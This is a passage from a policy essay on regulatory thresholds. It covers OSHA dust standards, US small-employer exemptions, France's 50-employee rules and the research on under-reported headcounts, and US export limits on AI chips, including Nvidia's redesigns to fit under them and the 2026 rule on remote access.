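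OSHA needed the second condition because dust from a material with very little beryllium can still exceed the beryllium limit. If a material is 0.1 per cent beryllium, each milligram of its dust contains 1 microgram of beryllium, so air with only 0.2 milligrams of that dust per cubic metre is already at the limit. OSHA's general limit for dust with no specific hazard is 15 milligrams per cubic metre, so an employer could meet it and still expose workers to as much as 75 times the beryllium limit.

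Abrasive blasting is a more extreme case. Workers clean steel by firing grit at it, often crushed coal slag, a glassy waste from power plants. According to OSHA, coal slag normally contains about 0.11 micrograms of beryllium per gram, or 0.00001 per cent, which is one ten-thousandth of the content cut-off. The air would have to hold about 1.8 grams of slag dust per cubic metre to reach the beryllium exposure limit. OSHA nonetheless found that blasting creates so much dust that it can expose workers above the limit, and an exemption based on content alone would have excluded all of these workers.

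In June 2017 OSHA proposed to keep the beryllium exposure limits in construction and shipyards but revoke the additional duties there, such as medical checks and exposure assessment. It argued that other standards already applied to blasting and welding, the main sources of exposure in those industries. This argument is reasonable for blasting, which older OSHA rules already covered and which creates so much dust that workers need a hood with its own air supply whether or not the dust contains beryllium. OSHA (2020) eventually kept a set of additional duties but adapted them to the work done in those industries.

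The argument is weaker for people who work near the blaster. ISHN's *OSHA issues final rule to lower beryllium levels* notes that blasters' helpers may be exposed too, and they may not have the same hood.

OSHA uses content alone as the threshold for some duties that concern the skin. According to Construction & Demolition Recycling, OSHA clarified in 2018 that it intended certain provisions of the general industry standard to apply only where skin could touch material containing at least 0.1 per cent beryllium. A content cut-off makes more sense for these duties because the skin touches the material directly and the amount of dust in the air matters less.

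### Silica and Table 1

Silica makes up a large share of sand, concrete, brick and many kinds of stone. A content cut-off would therefore be of little use, because almost every building site would exceed it. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica* (2016) instead excludes work in which a worker's average exposure over eight hours will stay below 25 micrograms per cubic metre, half the exposure limit, under any foreseeable conditions. Outside construction, the employer must have objective data to support the exclusion. The construction standard does not require such data, but an employer that wrongly relies on the exclusion is in breach.

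The words "any foreseeable conditions" make the exclusion much narrower. An employer cannot rely on dust controls to qualify. If cutting bricks dry would expose a worker to 200 micrograms, the standard applies even if a water spray keeps actual exposure at 10. An annual maintenance job that raises dust also counts as a foreseeable condition.

A company can stay outside the process safety standard by keeping a large ammonia tank mostly empty, but an employer that uses controls to keep silica dust low is still covered by the silica standard and must keep using those controls.

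Silica is hard to measure on a building site because a crew may cut kerbstones one day and drill a wall the next, and the job is often over before a laboratory returns the results. OSHA therefore gave construction employers an alternative, Table 1, which lists 18 common tasks and types of equipment and specifies the dust controls for each.

For a handheld power saw, the employer must use a model that continuously feeds water to the blade and must follow the manufacturer's instructions for keeping dust down. The worker also needs a respirator when sawing indoors, or when sawing outdoors for more than four hours in a shift. An employer that fully and properly follows the table does not have to measure exposure for that task or show that it is below 50 micrograms.

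Employers can measure exposure instead, and must for tasks that are not in the table. They may take samples on a fixed schedule or use the "performance option," which accepts any combination of air monitoring and objective data that describes exposure accurately. OSHA's *Summary of Major PRA-related Public Comments from Respirable Crystalline Silica Final Rule* acknowledges that some employers had difficulties with this option, while others, such as Arch Masonry, considered it necessary.

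Table 1 is easy to enforce, since an inspector can see whether a saw has water running to its blade, and a dishonest employer has no air-sampling filter to tamper with. But the table depends on OSHA's estimate of how well each control works. An employer who runs a saw exactly as the table requires is complying even if the worker beside it breathes 70 micrograms of silica per cubic meter of air. The table can also become outdated. If a new dry saw released less dust than a wet one, a builder who bought it would still have to measure exposure until OSHA revised the table.

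### Sharing a dusty job between workers

Every limit on an eight-hour average leaves employers the option of rotating workers. Suppose a job exposes whoever does it to 100 micrograms of silica per cubic metre, twice OSHA's limit. One worker who does it all day has an average exposure of 100. If two workers each do it for four hours and spend the other four in clean air, each has an average of

(100 × 4 + 0 × 4) ÷ 8 = 50

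The employer now meets the limit without removing any dust. Total exposure, calculated as concentration multiplied by hours, is 800 whether one worker does the job or two share it at 400 each. If five workers share the job equally, each averages 20, which is below the action level, but the total is still 800.

Whether rotating workers protects anyone depends on how the risk of disease rises with exposure. If the risk is proportional to the dose, as regulators often assume for substances that cause cancer, rotation spreads the risk over more people without changing the expected number of cancers. If a disease develops only above a certain lifetime dose, rotation might prevent it by keeping everyone below that dose. Silica causes both lung cancer and silicosis, a scarring of the lungs, so rotation could help prevent silicosis without reducing the number of lung cancers.

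Rotating workers also weakens the employer's incentive to reduce dust, since changing a work schedule usually costs less than installing ventilation. OSHA's asbestos and beryllium standards forbid employers from rotating workers to meet the exposure limits. The agency proposed the same ban for silica but left it out of the final rule. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that advises employers, had considered the ban well-intentioned but too broad.

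MSHA took the opposite view in its 2024 silica rule for mines, which expressly forbids rotating workers as a way to comply, according to Ogletree Deakins. The rule is still on hold. If it takes effect in its 2024 form, quarries will not be able to rotate stone cutters to meet the limit, although builders cutting the same stone will still be able to do so.

Table 1 also allows a form of worker rotation. One worker who uses a wet handheld saw outdoors for eight hours needs a respirator. If two workers each use it for four hours, neither needs one, because the requirement applies only above four hours, even though the saw makes the same amount of dust.

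### OSHA's proposals in 2025 and 2026

OSHA scheduled hearings, starting on 19 August 2026, on more than 20 proposed rules, most of which would loosen respirator requirements. Mondaq's list of the proposals includes asbestos but not beryllium or silica. For asbestos and 15 other substances, the main change would let employers choose from more types of respirator. The proposals it describes would not alter the 1 per cent definition of asbestos-containing material, the beryllium exemption, Table 1 or the bans on rotation.

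OSHA's proposal to stop requiring medical evaluations for workers who wear filtering facepiece respirators (the disposable masks common on building sites) would still affect some silica workers. These masks meet the respirator requirement for many Table 1 tasks, so a builder could give a worker one for a full day of sawing without first having a health professional check that the worker can safely breathe through it.

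## Rules that start at a number of employees

Many workplace rules apply only once a firm has a certain number of employees. Unlike a threshold in pounds of ammonia or micrograms of silica, this number measures the size of the employer rather than the hazard. A roofer faces the same fall whether the firm has ten workers or a thousand, so the case for exempting small firms rests mainly on the cost of compliance, which is higher per worker in a small firm. Headcount is a proxy for a firm's ability to pay that cost, as revenue is in some US state laws on AI developers.

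### Small employers in the United States

Most US employers with more than ten employees must keep records of work injuries and illnesses, though some industries are exempt. Smaller employers must keep them only if OSHA or the Bureau of Labor Statistics tells them to in writing, according to OSHA's *Scope*. They must still report any death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye.

The rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Partial exemption for employers with 10 or fewer employees*, uses the whole company's highest headcount in the last calendar year. A chain of five shops with four workers each has 20 employees, so it is too big for the exemption. A single shop with eight workers is also too big if it takes on four more in December.

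Congress also limits inspections through two clauses in the annual act that funds OSHA. The clauses leave employers' legal duties in place but forbid the agency to spend money enforcing them. Both apply to employers that have had no more than ten employees at any time in the past 12 months.

One clause covers small employers in low-hazard industries. An industry qualifies if injuries and illnesses that keep workers off the job, or move them to lighter or different work, occur at a rate below the national average. According to OSHA's 2026 notice on the exemptions, that average was 1.4 cases per 100 full-time workers in 2024, and OSHA has used this figure for inspections opened since 22 January 2026. The other clause covers farms, unless they have run a temporary labour camp in the previous 12 months.

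OSHA's *Enforcement Exemptions and Limitations under the Annual Appropriations Act* (2024) tells inspectors what they may do in each case:

| OSHA activity | Small farm | Small firm in a low-hazard industry |
|---|---|---|
| Planned safety inspection | No | No |
| Planned health inspection | No | Yes |
| Inspection after a current employee complains | No | Yes, with limited fines |
| Inspection after a worker dies | No | Yes |
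| Inspection after one worker loses a hand in an accident | No | Generally no |
| Advice and training | No | Yes |

The farm clause bars OSHA from almost all activity on exempt farms. OSHA may not investigate a death there, teach the farmer how to prevent one, or enforce the General Duty Clause. States that run their own safety programmes can still inspect small farms if they use no federal money to do so.

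Claims Journal's *OSHA Bows to Pressure* (2014) dates the farm ban to 1976. In February 2014, the Labor Department withdrew a 2011 memo that many members of Congress said could lead to regulation of small family farms. The current directive distinguishes farming from other activities on the same land. An exempt farm may store and sell its own grain without inspection, but OSHA can inspect its storage of grain from other farms. The directive also treats growing carrots as farming but cutting them into "baby" carrots as food manufacturing.

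Unlike the farm ban, the low-hazard test has the weakness of relying on an average injury rate for the whole industry. Suppose 90 per cent of an industry's workers are in large firms with an injury rate of 1.0, and the other 10 per cent are in small firms with a rate of 4.0. The average is 1.3, so the industry counts as low-hazard, and OSHA can't make planned safety inspections of the small firms despite their high rate.

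The test also leaves out deaths. Comparing death rates by size would help show whether the exemptions protect dangerous employers, but only if researchers separate workplace size from firm size. A bank branch with eight staff is a small workplace in a large firm, and neither the recordkeeping exemption for small employers nor the low-hazard clause covers it. A high death rate at small workplaces could come from independent businesses, branches of large companies, or both.

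Deaths are too rare at a single small firm for its record to show how dangerous it is. If an industry has 4 deaths a year per 100,000 workers, a firm with ten workers can expect one death every 2,500 years. Permission to inspect after a death therefore gives OSHA very few chances to find a hazard at any one small firm.

### Family members, contractors and agency workers

The farm exemption depends on who counts as an employee. The farmer's spouse, parents and children do not count, but foreign workers on temporary agricultural visas do. A farm with ten hired workers and five family members is therefore exempt. The number of acres or machines does not affect the exemption.

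OSHA treats each contractor on a building site as a separate employer. If six subcontractors in low-hazard industries each have ten workers on one site, OSHA must leave all 60 out of its planned safety inspections, but a single subcontractor with 60 workers would not be exempt. The exemption does not combine the contractors' headcounts, so splitting the same work among small firms can remove it from planned inspections.

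Farm labour contractors, who supply crews to growers, count as farming operations themselves. A farmer with ten employees who hires ten more pickers directly will lose the exemption for at least a year. If the farmer instead brings in a contractor with a crew of ten, and OSHA regards the contractor as the crew's employer, both businesses can remain exempt.

French labour law closes much of this gap by counting agency workers at the company where they work, in proportion to the time they spent there over the previous 12 months. Agency workers who replace absent employees do not count. A company with 46 full-time employees and eight full-time agency workers who each worked there for six months has a headcount of 50. Moving jobs to an agency therefore doesn't usually bring a French company below a threshold.

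### France's duties at 50 employees

A French company with 50 employees must set up a profit-sharing scheme. Under the rules in force until 2017, it also had to set up a health and safety committee and an elected works council, which had its own budget and paid time for its members. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) lists other burdens that began at 50 employees, including greater liability for workplace accidents and higher costs for collective dismissals.

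A company had time to act after hiring its fiftieth worker. In 2015, for example, the duty to hold works council elections began only after the company had employed at least 50 people for 12 months, consecutive or not, within the last three years. The company then had a year to hold the elections.

Economists have studied this threshold closely because French tax returns show a large spike in the number of firms with 49 employees. They measure the spike against a curve fitted to firms well away from the threshold. In an invented example, the results might look like this:

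| Employees | Firms predicted | Firms counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 210 | 400 | +190 |
| 50 | 200 | 90 | −110 |
| 51–59 | 1,530 | 1,450 | −80 |

There are 190 more firms than expected with 49 employees and 190 fewer with 50 to 59. The simplest explanation is that 190 firms that would have had 50 to 59 employees stopped at 49, but the table would look the same if those firms had kept hiring and reported 49.

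Garicano and colleagues fitted a power law to the sizes of French firms. They used tax records covering about 2.2 million firms a year from 1995 to 2007, and based their main estimates on manufacturers in 2000. Under a power law, the number of firms falls by a constant percentage for each given percentage increase in size, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The French data followed such a line up to a bulge just below 50 employees, dipped until about 59, and then followed a lower, parallel line.

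The cost estimate depends more on the lower line than on the spike. A one-off fixed cost of compliance would produce a spike and a gap but would barely affect much larger firms. A cost for every worker makes all firms above the threshold hire fewer people, which lowers the whole line. In the main estimate, the duties cost as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on wages.

That figure depends on how quickly extra workers become less useful as a firm grows. In the model,

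output = manager's ability × workers^θ

and a lower θ means that each extra worker adds less. The main estimate assumes that θ is 0.8. At 0.5 the implied tax rises to 5.9 per cent, and at 0.9 it falls to 0.7 per cent. The data on firm sizes were not rich enough to determine θ, so the researchers took it from other work or estimated it from firms' output.

They put the cost to the French economy at 1.3 per cent of GDP if wages can fall freely to absorb the cost, and 3.4 per cent under their main assumption that wages adjust only partly. The larger figure includes about 140,000 lost jobs. In an earlier draft using data from 2002 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues put the loss below 1 per cent with flexible wages and above 5 per cent with rigid ones.

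Nearly all of the 1.3 per cent is the cost of complying, which the calculation treats as pure waste. Output lost because workers end up in the wrong firms is only 0.02 per cent of GDP. If the safety committee prevents accidents, some of the compliance cost is not waste. Garicano and colleagues looked for evidence that workers valued the protections enough to accept lower pay in firms above the threshold, and found none. They acknowledged that fewer accidents could also reduce public health costs, a saving that wages would not reflect.

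*Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) models the duties differently, as a one-off cost the first time a firm reaches 50 employees plus a continuing payroll tax. Garicano and colleagues object that if the cost were mainly one-off, firms that had already paid it would have little reason to stop at 49 later. In their data, firms that had been above the threshold in the previous five years still clustered at 49.

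### Firms that reported 49 employees and had more

Garicano and colleagues doubted that firms were lying about their headcount. False statements to the authorities could lead to heavy fines and prison, and France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Investment per worker also rose just below the 50-employee threshold, as it would if firms were buying machines instead of hiring. Firms that were not part of a larger group showed the same break at 50, so splitting companies into subsidiaries could not fully explain it.

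The evidence on investment per worker is weaker than it looks if firms misreport how many workers they have. A firm with 55 workers that invests €550,000 spends €10,000 per worker. If it reports only 49 workers, its investment appears to be about €11,200 per worker.

*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) checks the tax returns against payroll records, which employers file for each worker so that the social security system can calculate benefits such as pensions. The paper uses the start and end dates of every job to calculate headcount as defined on the tax form, and the spike at 49 disappears.

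Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data and found a weaker break, but said their cost estimates held up. They noted that the official full-time-equivalent figures left out almost a quarter of jobs, mostly short or low-paid ones. Askenazy and colleagues avoided that problem by using individual job records, and still found no break at 50 employees.

The number of workers a firm reports often differs from its payroll by a few even where no duty is at stake, so a mismatch alone does not prove that the firm lied. But the pattern of mismatches is much harder to explain as honest error. The share of firms reporting fewer workers than their payroll showed rose from about 50 per cent to 70 per cent near the threshold. Reports that were one worker too low became much more common among firms with 50 workers, reports that were two too low became much more common among firms with 51, and so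 on, with the reported figure being 49 each time. Some firms with more than 70 workers reported 49.

If errors in the payroll data had spread a real spike across neighbouring sizes, they would have done so in both directions. Some firms that truly had 49 workers would appear in the payroll data with 50, and others with 48. The second group would seem to have reported one worker too many, and the researchers found no such cluster.

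French firms could get away with under-reporting their headcount in their filed accounts because the tax authorities did not generally use that number to calculate tax. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with payroll declarations, where mistakes can bring heavy fines for each worker left out. The false number was useful because many companies' filed accounts were public, and a union looking for companies without a works council could see the reported size on a website but not the payroll.

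The legal headcount was a different number, based on working hours, and employees could rarely calculate it. The law gave an auditor appointed by the works council full access to the necessary records, but workers still trying to establish a council had no such auditor. In one case, workers sued in 2009 over profit-sharing for 2005, and France's highest civil court did not decide the headcount until 2017. For one of the disputed months, the works council's auditor had counted 50.31 workers and the employer's auditor 49.98.

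Works councils followed the reported number. Among single-site firms, the share with a council, or an attempt to elect one, rose from about 25 per cent to 60 per cent when the declared headcount reached 50. It did not jump when the headcount from payroll reached 50. More than half of the firms with about 70 full-time-equivalent workers had filed no election report at all. (A council election is an imperfect sign of whether a company had a working safety committee, but the law tied the two closely together.)

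This undermines the usual reading of the spike. If a false report costs almost nothing, some managers will file one for even a modest saving, so the size of the spike is weak evidence of how much the duties cost. It also means that many firms above 50 employees were not paying for the duties attributed to them in the cost models.

Askenazy and colleagues found that firms declaring 50 or more employees earned about €1,100 less profit per employee than those declaring just under 50, or some €55,000 per firm. They attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit-sharing. That seems too high, because they put a works council's budget, 0.2 per cent of payroll, at €29,000 for a firm with 50 employees. At the average pay in their data, it would be about €2,900. With that correction, the two duties account for roughly €30,000. Much of that money went to workers, so it is a cost to the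 owners but not necessarily to the economy.

They also found that, with growth measured from payroll, firms declaring 49 employees grew about as fast as those just above the threshold. This counts against a large effect on hiring, although the two groups may differ in other ways. But real headcounts changed slightly less from year to year near the threshold, so some firms probably held back on hiring.

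### Remedies for shrinking and for false reports

If firms really stop hiring at 49 employees, the threshold reduces employment and output. The government could weaken the incentive to stay small by phasing in the duties, for example by requiring a smaller safety committee at 40 employees and a full one at 80. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the committees protect workers and how many firms would otherwise stay small.

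If a firm has 55 employees and reports 49, its workers lack protections that the law gives them. Raising the threshold to 100 would exempt such firms and give larger ones a reason to report 99. It would be better to use payroll records, which the government already holds, to determine which firms have the duties, and to give employees access to the result. Askenazy and colleagues recommend systematic checks of this kind and note that labour inspectors had not used the payroll data for them.

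Better checks on reported headcounts could also lead more firms to actually shrink. A manager who has 55 workers and can no longer report 49 may cut the workforce to 49. The spike in firms with 49 workers would then be a more reliable basis for estimating the cost of the duties, and the government would have a stronger reason to phase them in.

### Delaying duties under the 2019 reform

France softened its thresholds with the PACTE law of 22 May 2019, which delays some duties until a firm has been above the threshold for several years. Supporters justified the change by citing the high estimates of the thresholds' cost, including those of Garicano and colleagues.

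A delay helps firms that cross the threshold briefly much more than firms that expect to stay above it. Suppose a duty costs €10,000 a year, a firm discounts future costs at 5 per cent a year, and the delay is five years. If the firm stays above the threshold indefinitely, the delay cuts the present value of the cost by 22 per cent, from €200,000 to about €157,000. If it grows for a three-year contract and then shrinks back below the threshold, it pays nothing because the duty never takes effect.

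Askenazy and colleagues suggest that some managers under-reported their headcount to put off the duties for a few years. They found that under-reporting was largely temporary. Ten years later, firms that had under-reported were almost as likely as similar firms to declare 50 or more employees. The legal delay lets firms postpone the duties lawfully, which removes part of the reason to lie, but workers still wait for the protection.

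The delay can also give firms a new reason to cut jobs. If the years above the threshold must be consecutive, a firm with 52 employees can cut three jobs near the end of the delay and restart the count. Such a firm might spend most of a decade above 50 without taking on the delayed duties. Researchers would have to look for firms that shrink just before the deadline, since a chart of firm sizes in a single year could miss them.

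The payroll study uses data up to 2015, so it cannot test the reform. Comparing tax returns from before and after 2019 would also be a poor test, because other rules changed around the same time. Since August 2016, companies that declare fewer than 50 employees have been able to keep their accounts confidential, which gives them another reason to report 49. France also merged works councils with other staff bodies after 2017. Payroll records would be a better test because they can show whether more firms actually grew past 50 and whether they stayed there when the delayed duties began.

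## Performance limits on AI chips exported to China

When the United States restricted sales of fast AI chips to China, Nvidia, the leading maker, designed new chips that fell just under the limits. Their specifications show which numbers Nvidia changed each time and are the clearest record of products built to fit under an AI-related threshold. A French company that reported 49 employees might really have had 55, but a chip maker has less room to misstate a chip's speed because it publishes the figure to win customers.

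### The October 2022 test

AI developers train and run large models on thousands of linked, specialised chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive goods, restricted sales of these chips to China in October 2022. It wanted to limit China's use of AI and supercomputers for weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

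Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence only if it reached two thresholds at once. One was a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, not counting its memory. The other was a processing score of 4,800:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

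Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a maker can quote several speeds for the same chip. Multiplying each speed by the length of the numbers in bits makes the speeds comparable. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip's score varies with the length of the numbers, the highest score counts. BIS takes the speed from the maker's own manual or brochure. It would normally refuse a licence for any chip that reached both thresholds.

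Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, about 4 per cent over the limit. Its transfer rate is exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

### The A800 and H800

The restrictions applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to lower only one figure. It made the A800, an A100 with a lower transfer rate, and then made the H800 from its newer and much faster H100 in the same way.

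| Chip | Processing score | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Licence needed for China in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

A Chinese company could therefore buy an H800 without a licence, although the H800's processing score was three times that of the A100, which the rule restricted.

There is little doubt that the threshold caused Nvidia to change its chips, whereas it is hard to tell whether the threshold caused the change at the chemical plants that left EPA's register. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), an account by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, states that the H800 has a lower transfer rate "for regulatory compliance". The H800 is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more for scientific simulation than for AI. CSET, a research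 centre at Georgetown University, likewise says that Nvidia designed its chips for China around the transfer rate.

Selling an A800 to China in 2022 was lawful, so it was avoidance of the export restrictions rather than evasion. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, nevertheless spoke of closing "pathways to evade our restrictions" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*.

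### Performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the test after a year. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips outside the 2022 rule could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones. BIS dropped the transfer-rate test, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. Officials said the new rule would cover both the A800 and the H800, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily.

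BIS could instead have kept the transfer-rate test and lowered the threshold to 300. Nvidia could then have sold a chip with a rate of 299, and its customers could have made up some of the difference with better network equipment.

Relying on the processing score alone would have left another way out. The unit of account was a single chip, and no aggregation rule added up the chips in an order. A buyer could have replaced one chip that scored 4,992 with three that scored 1,664 each. BIS therefore added a second measure:

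performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Total processing performance is essentially the 2022 score. BIS defined it more precisely because exporters had complained that they could calculate the old score in several ways. The area includes only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors.

An A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. If Nvidia split the same design into three chips, each would have a third of the performance and a third of the area, so the density would be the same. To lower the density, a maker has to use more silicon for the same performance, which costs more.

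For chips meant for data centres, the 2023 limits were:

| Total processing performance | Density at which a licence is needed | Density at which notice is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | – |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 5.92 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |
| Under 1,600 | None | None |

Where the seller only had to notify BIS, the agency had 25 days to allow the sale or require a licence. This lower tier resembles the action level in a dust standard.

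The revised test still left out chips that scored below 1,600, whatever their density. Ten of them could match the processing performance of one H100, but each would need its own memory, packaging and connections. Mainly to spare gaming products, BIS also exempted chips that scored below 4,800 and were not designed or marketed for data centres. Even so, BIS had narrowed the gaps in the rule partly by making it more overinclusive. As CSET notes, the revision covered many chips beyond those that developers need to train the most advanced models.

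### How the H20 fit the new limits

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, used a piece of silicon the same size as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, but with far less processing power. Its reported speed is 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

total processing performance = 148 × 16 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

A chip with that performance requires notice only if its density is 3.2 or more, so Nvidia could sell the H20 without a licence or notice. If the H20's performance had been just 32 points higher, at 2,400, the notice requirement would have started at a density of 1.6, which the chip well exceeded.

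The density limit did raise Nvidia's costs. A chip that scores 2,368 needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon to stay below 3.2, so Nvidia could not use a small, cheap chip. It used as much silicon as an H100 contains, for about 15 per cent of the processing performance.

But BIS's thresholds no longer included the transfer rate, so Nvidia could give the H20 the same 900 gigabytes per second as the H100. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 thresholds covered memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory. The H20's memory bandwidth is about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100.

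Memory bandwidth matters a great deal when a model is generating an answer. The model produces one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters and the stored results from earlier in the conversation, but it does little arithmetic on each number it reads. Zhao and colleagues therefore identify memory access as the main bottleneck at this stage.

Suppose a model has 40 billion parameters of one byte each, and a chip reads all of them for every token. An H20 can read 40 gigabytes 100 times a second, which limits it to 100 tokens a second. An H100's limit is about 84. At two operations per parameter, 100 tokens a second requires 8 trillion operations a second, less than 3 per cent of what an H20 can do with 8-bit numbers, so more processing power would hardly increase its speed.

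This example exaggerates the H20's advantage, because data centres usually serve many users at once. The chip can then use each parameter it reads for all their answers, so it does more arithmetic for each read. Training also requires much more arithmetic, and a developer would need almost seven H20s to match the processing performance of one H100.

### DeepSeek's use of the H800

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It also runs V3 and its reasoning model, R1, on H800s, using groups of 32 to process users' prompts and groups of 144 to generate the answers, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

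DeepSeek published V3 about 14 months after BIS revised the rule. The revision restricted new exports of the H800, but Chinese companies could keep using the chips they already had.

The reduced transfer rate affected how DeepSeek designed the model and its equipment. Zhao and colleagues avoided a common training method that splits the work within each layer of the model among several chips, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly. They also gave each eight-chip server eight fast network cards to compensate for the slower links between its chips.

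The engineers then changed how V3 sends data between servers. V3 sends each token to eight of 256 small subnetworks called experts. If those eight were on eight different servers, the token would cross the slow network between servers eight times. DeepSeek divided the experts into eight groups, put each group on one server and limited each token to four servers. The chips inside a server could then pass the token along over their faster links.

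For these workarounds, DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, about 15 per cent, to move data during training. Its network could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000.

### Whether the redesigns defeated the controls

The evidence on the A800 and H800 mostly suggests that Nvidia's redesign defeated the export control. Nvidia changed one specification that counted under the rule, and BIS concluded that chips outside the rule were nearly as good for training. DeepSeek then used the H800 to train a model it considered state of the art.

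A defender of the 2022 rule could reply that it worked as written. It barred chips that combined fast processing with fast links, and Chinese buyers did not get that combination. DeepSeek had to devote engineering time and part of each chip's capacity to compensating for slower links. With H100s, it might have trained a better model, or the same one sooner. Nobody can run that comparison, and DeepSeek has some reason to stress how much it achieved with limited equipment.

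The small size of DeepSeek's cluster is weaker evidence that the 2022 thresholds worked. The thresholds limited each chip's performance but not how many H800s a company could buy, so the shortage that Zhao and colleagues describe was probably caused more by the 2023 revision or other restrictions. Smuggling of banned chips also makes it harder to judge how much Chinese developers achieved with only the chips redesigned to comply.

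The defence works better for the H20. BIS wanted to restrict the processing power available for training, and Nvidia had to cut the chip's processing power by about 85 per cent. Chinese companies could still buy a very capable chip for running models, but it was a poor substitute for an H100 in most training.

The difference between training and running a model has since become less clear. Developers now train reasoning models partly by having them generate many answers and reinforcing the better ones. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating those answers a critical bottleneck in this training. The H20's memory bandwidth therefore helps with part of the training that the 2023 limits were meant to slow.

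### Licences for the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, even though it was below every published threshold. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or transfer rate. The 2023 thresholds had not included either measure. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge linked to the controls, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

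The government had blocked the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under the thresholds, but cleared it for sale later that year. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Like the H100's, its total processing performance is about 15,800, more than three times the licence threshold and almost seven times the H20's figure.

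Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials worried the restrictions were pushing Chinese companies to develop their own chips, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C. Selling China the H200, an older Nvidia chip, might slow that effort while the United States withheld the newest ones. Selling it is risky because it is still powerful enough to train large modern models.

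BIS made this change through its licensing policy in January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their own customers. The 2022 and 2023 performance thresholds had not capped the number of chips China could buy.

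Chinese officials then became the main obstacle. By May the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explaining why that the company had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet cleared to enter mainland China.

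### The November 2026 limit on rented computing

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time at a foreign data centre. BIS previously advised that its export rules did not apply to providing computing power, because the provider did not send the customer any chips, software or technology. A note by the law firm WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls this a critical loophole. BIS knew about the problem by 2023, when it asked cloud companies and others for advice on regulating it.

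A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its purpose is to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule applies when a company knows that restricted chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The same limit applies to access by companies from Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS can add together "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads.

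TechCrunch estimates that the limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s (cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have a combined total of about 32 million, so renting a similar cluster abroad would put the data centre well over the limit.

BIS had used density to discourage buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. In the new rule, it adds the covered chips together. But a Chinese company might rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. It would struggle to train one large model across them, although it could run a separate copy of a finished model at each. The limit therefore probably restricts training more than it restricts the use of existing models.

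The new rule also applies to chips already installed, unlike the 2023 revision, which left China's H800s in use. If a foreign data centre starts providing this much computing to a Chinese company, it needs permission from BIS. Operators that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

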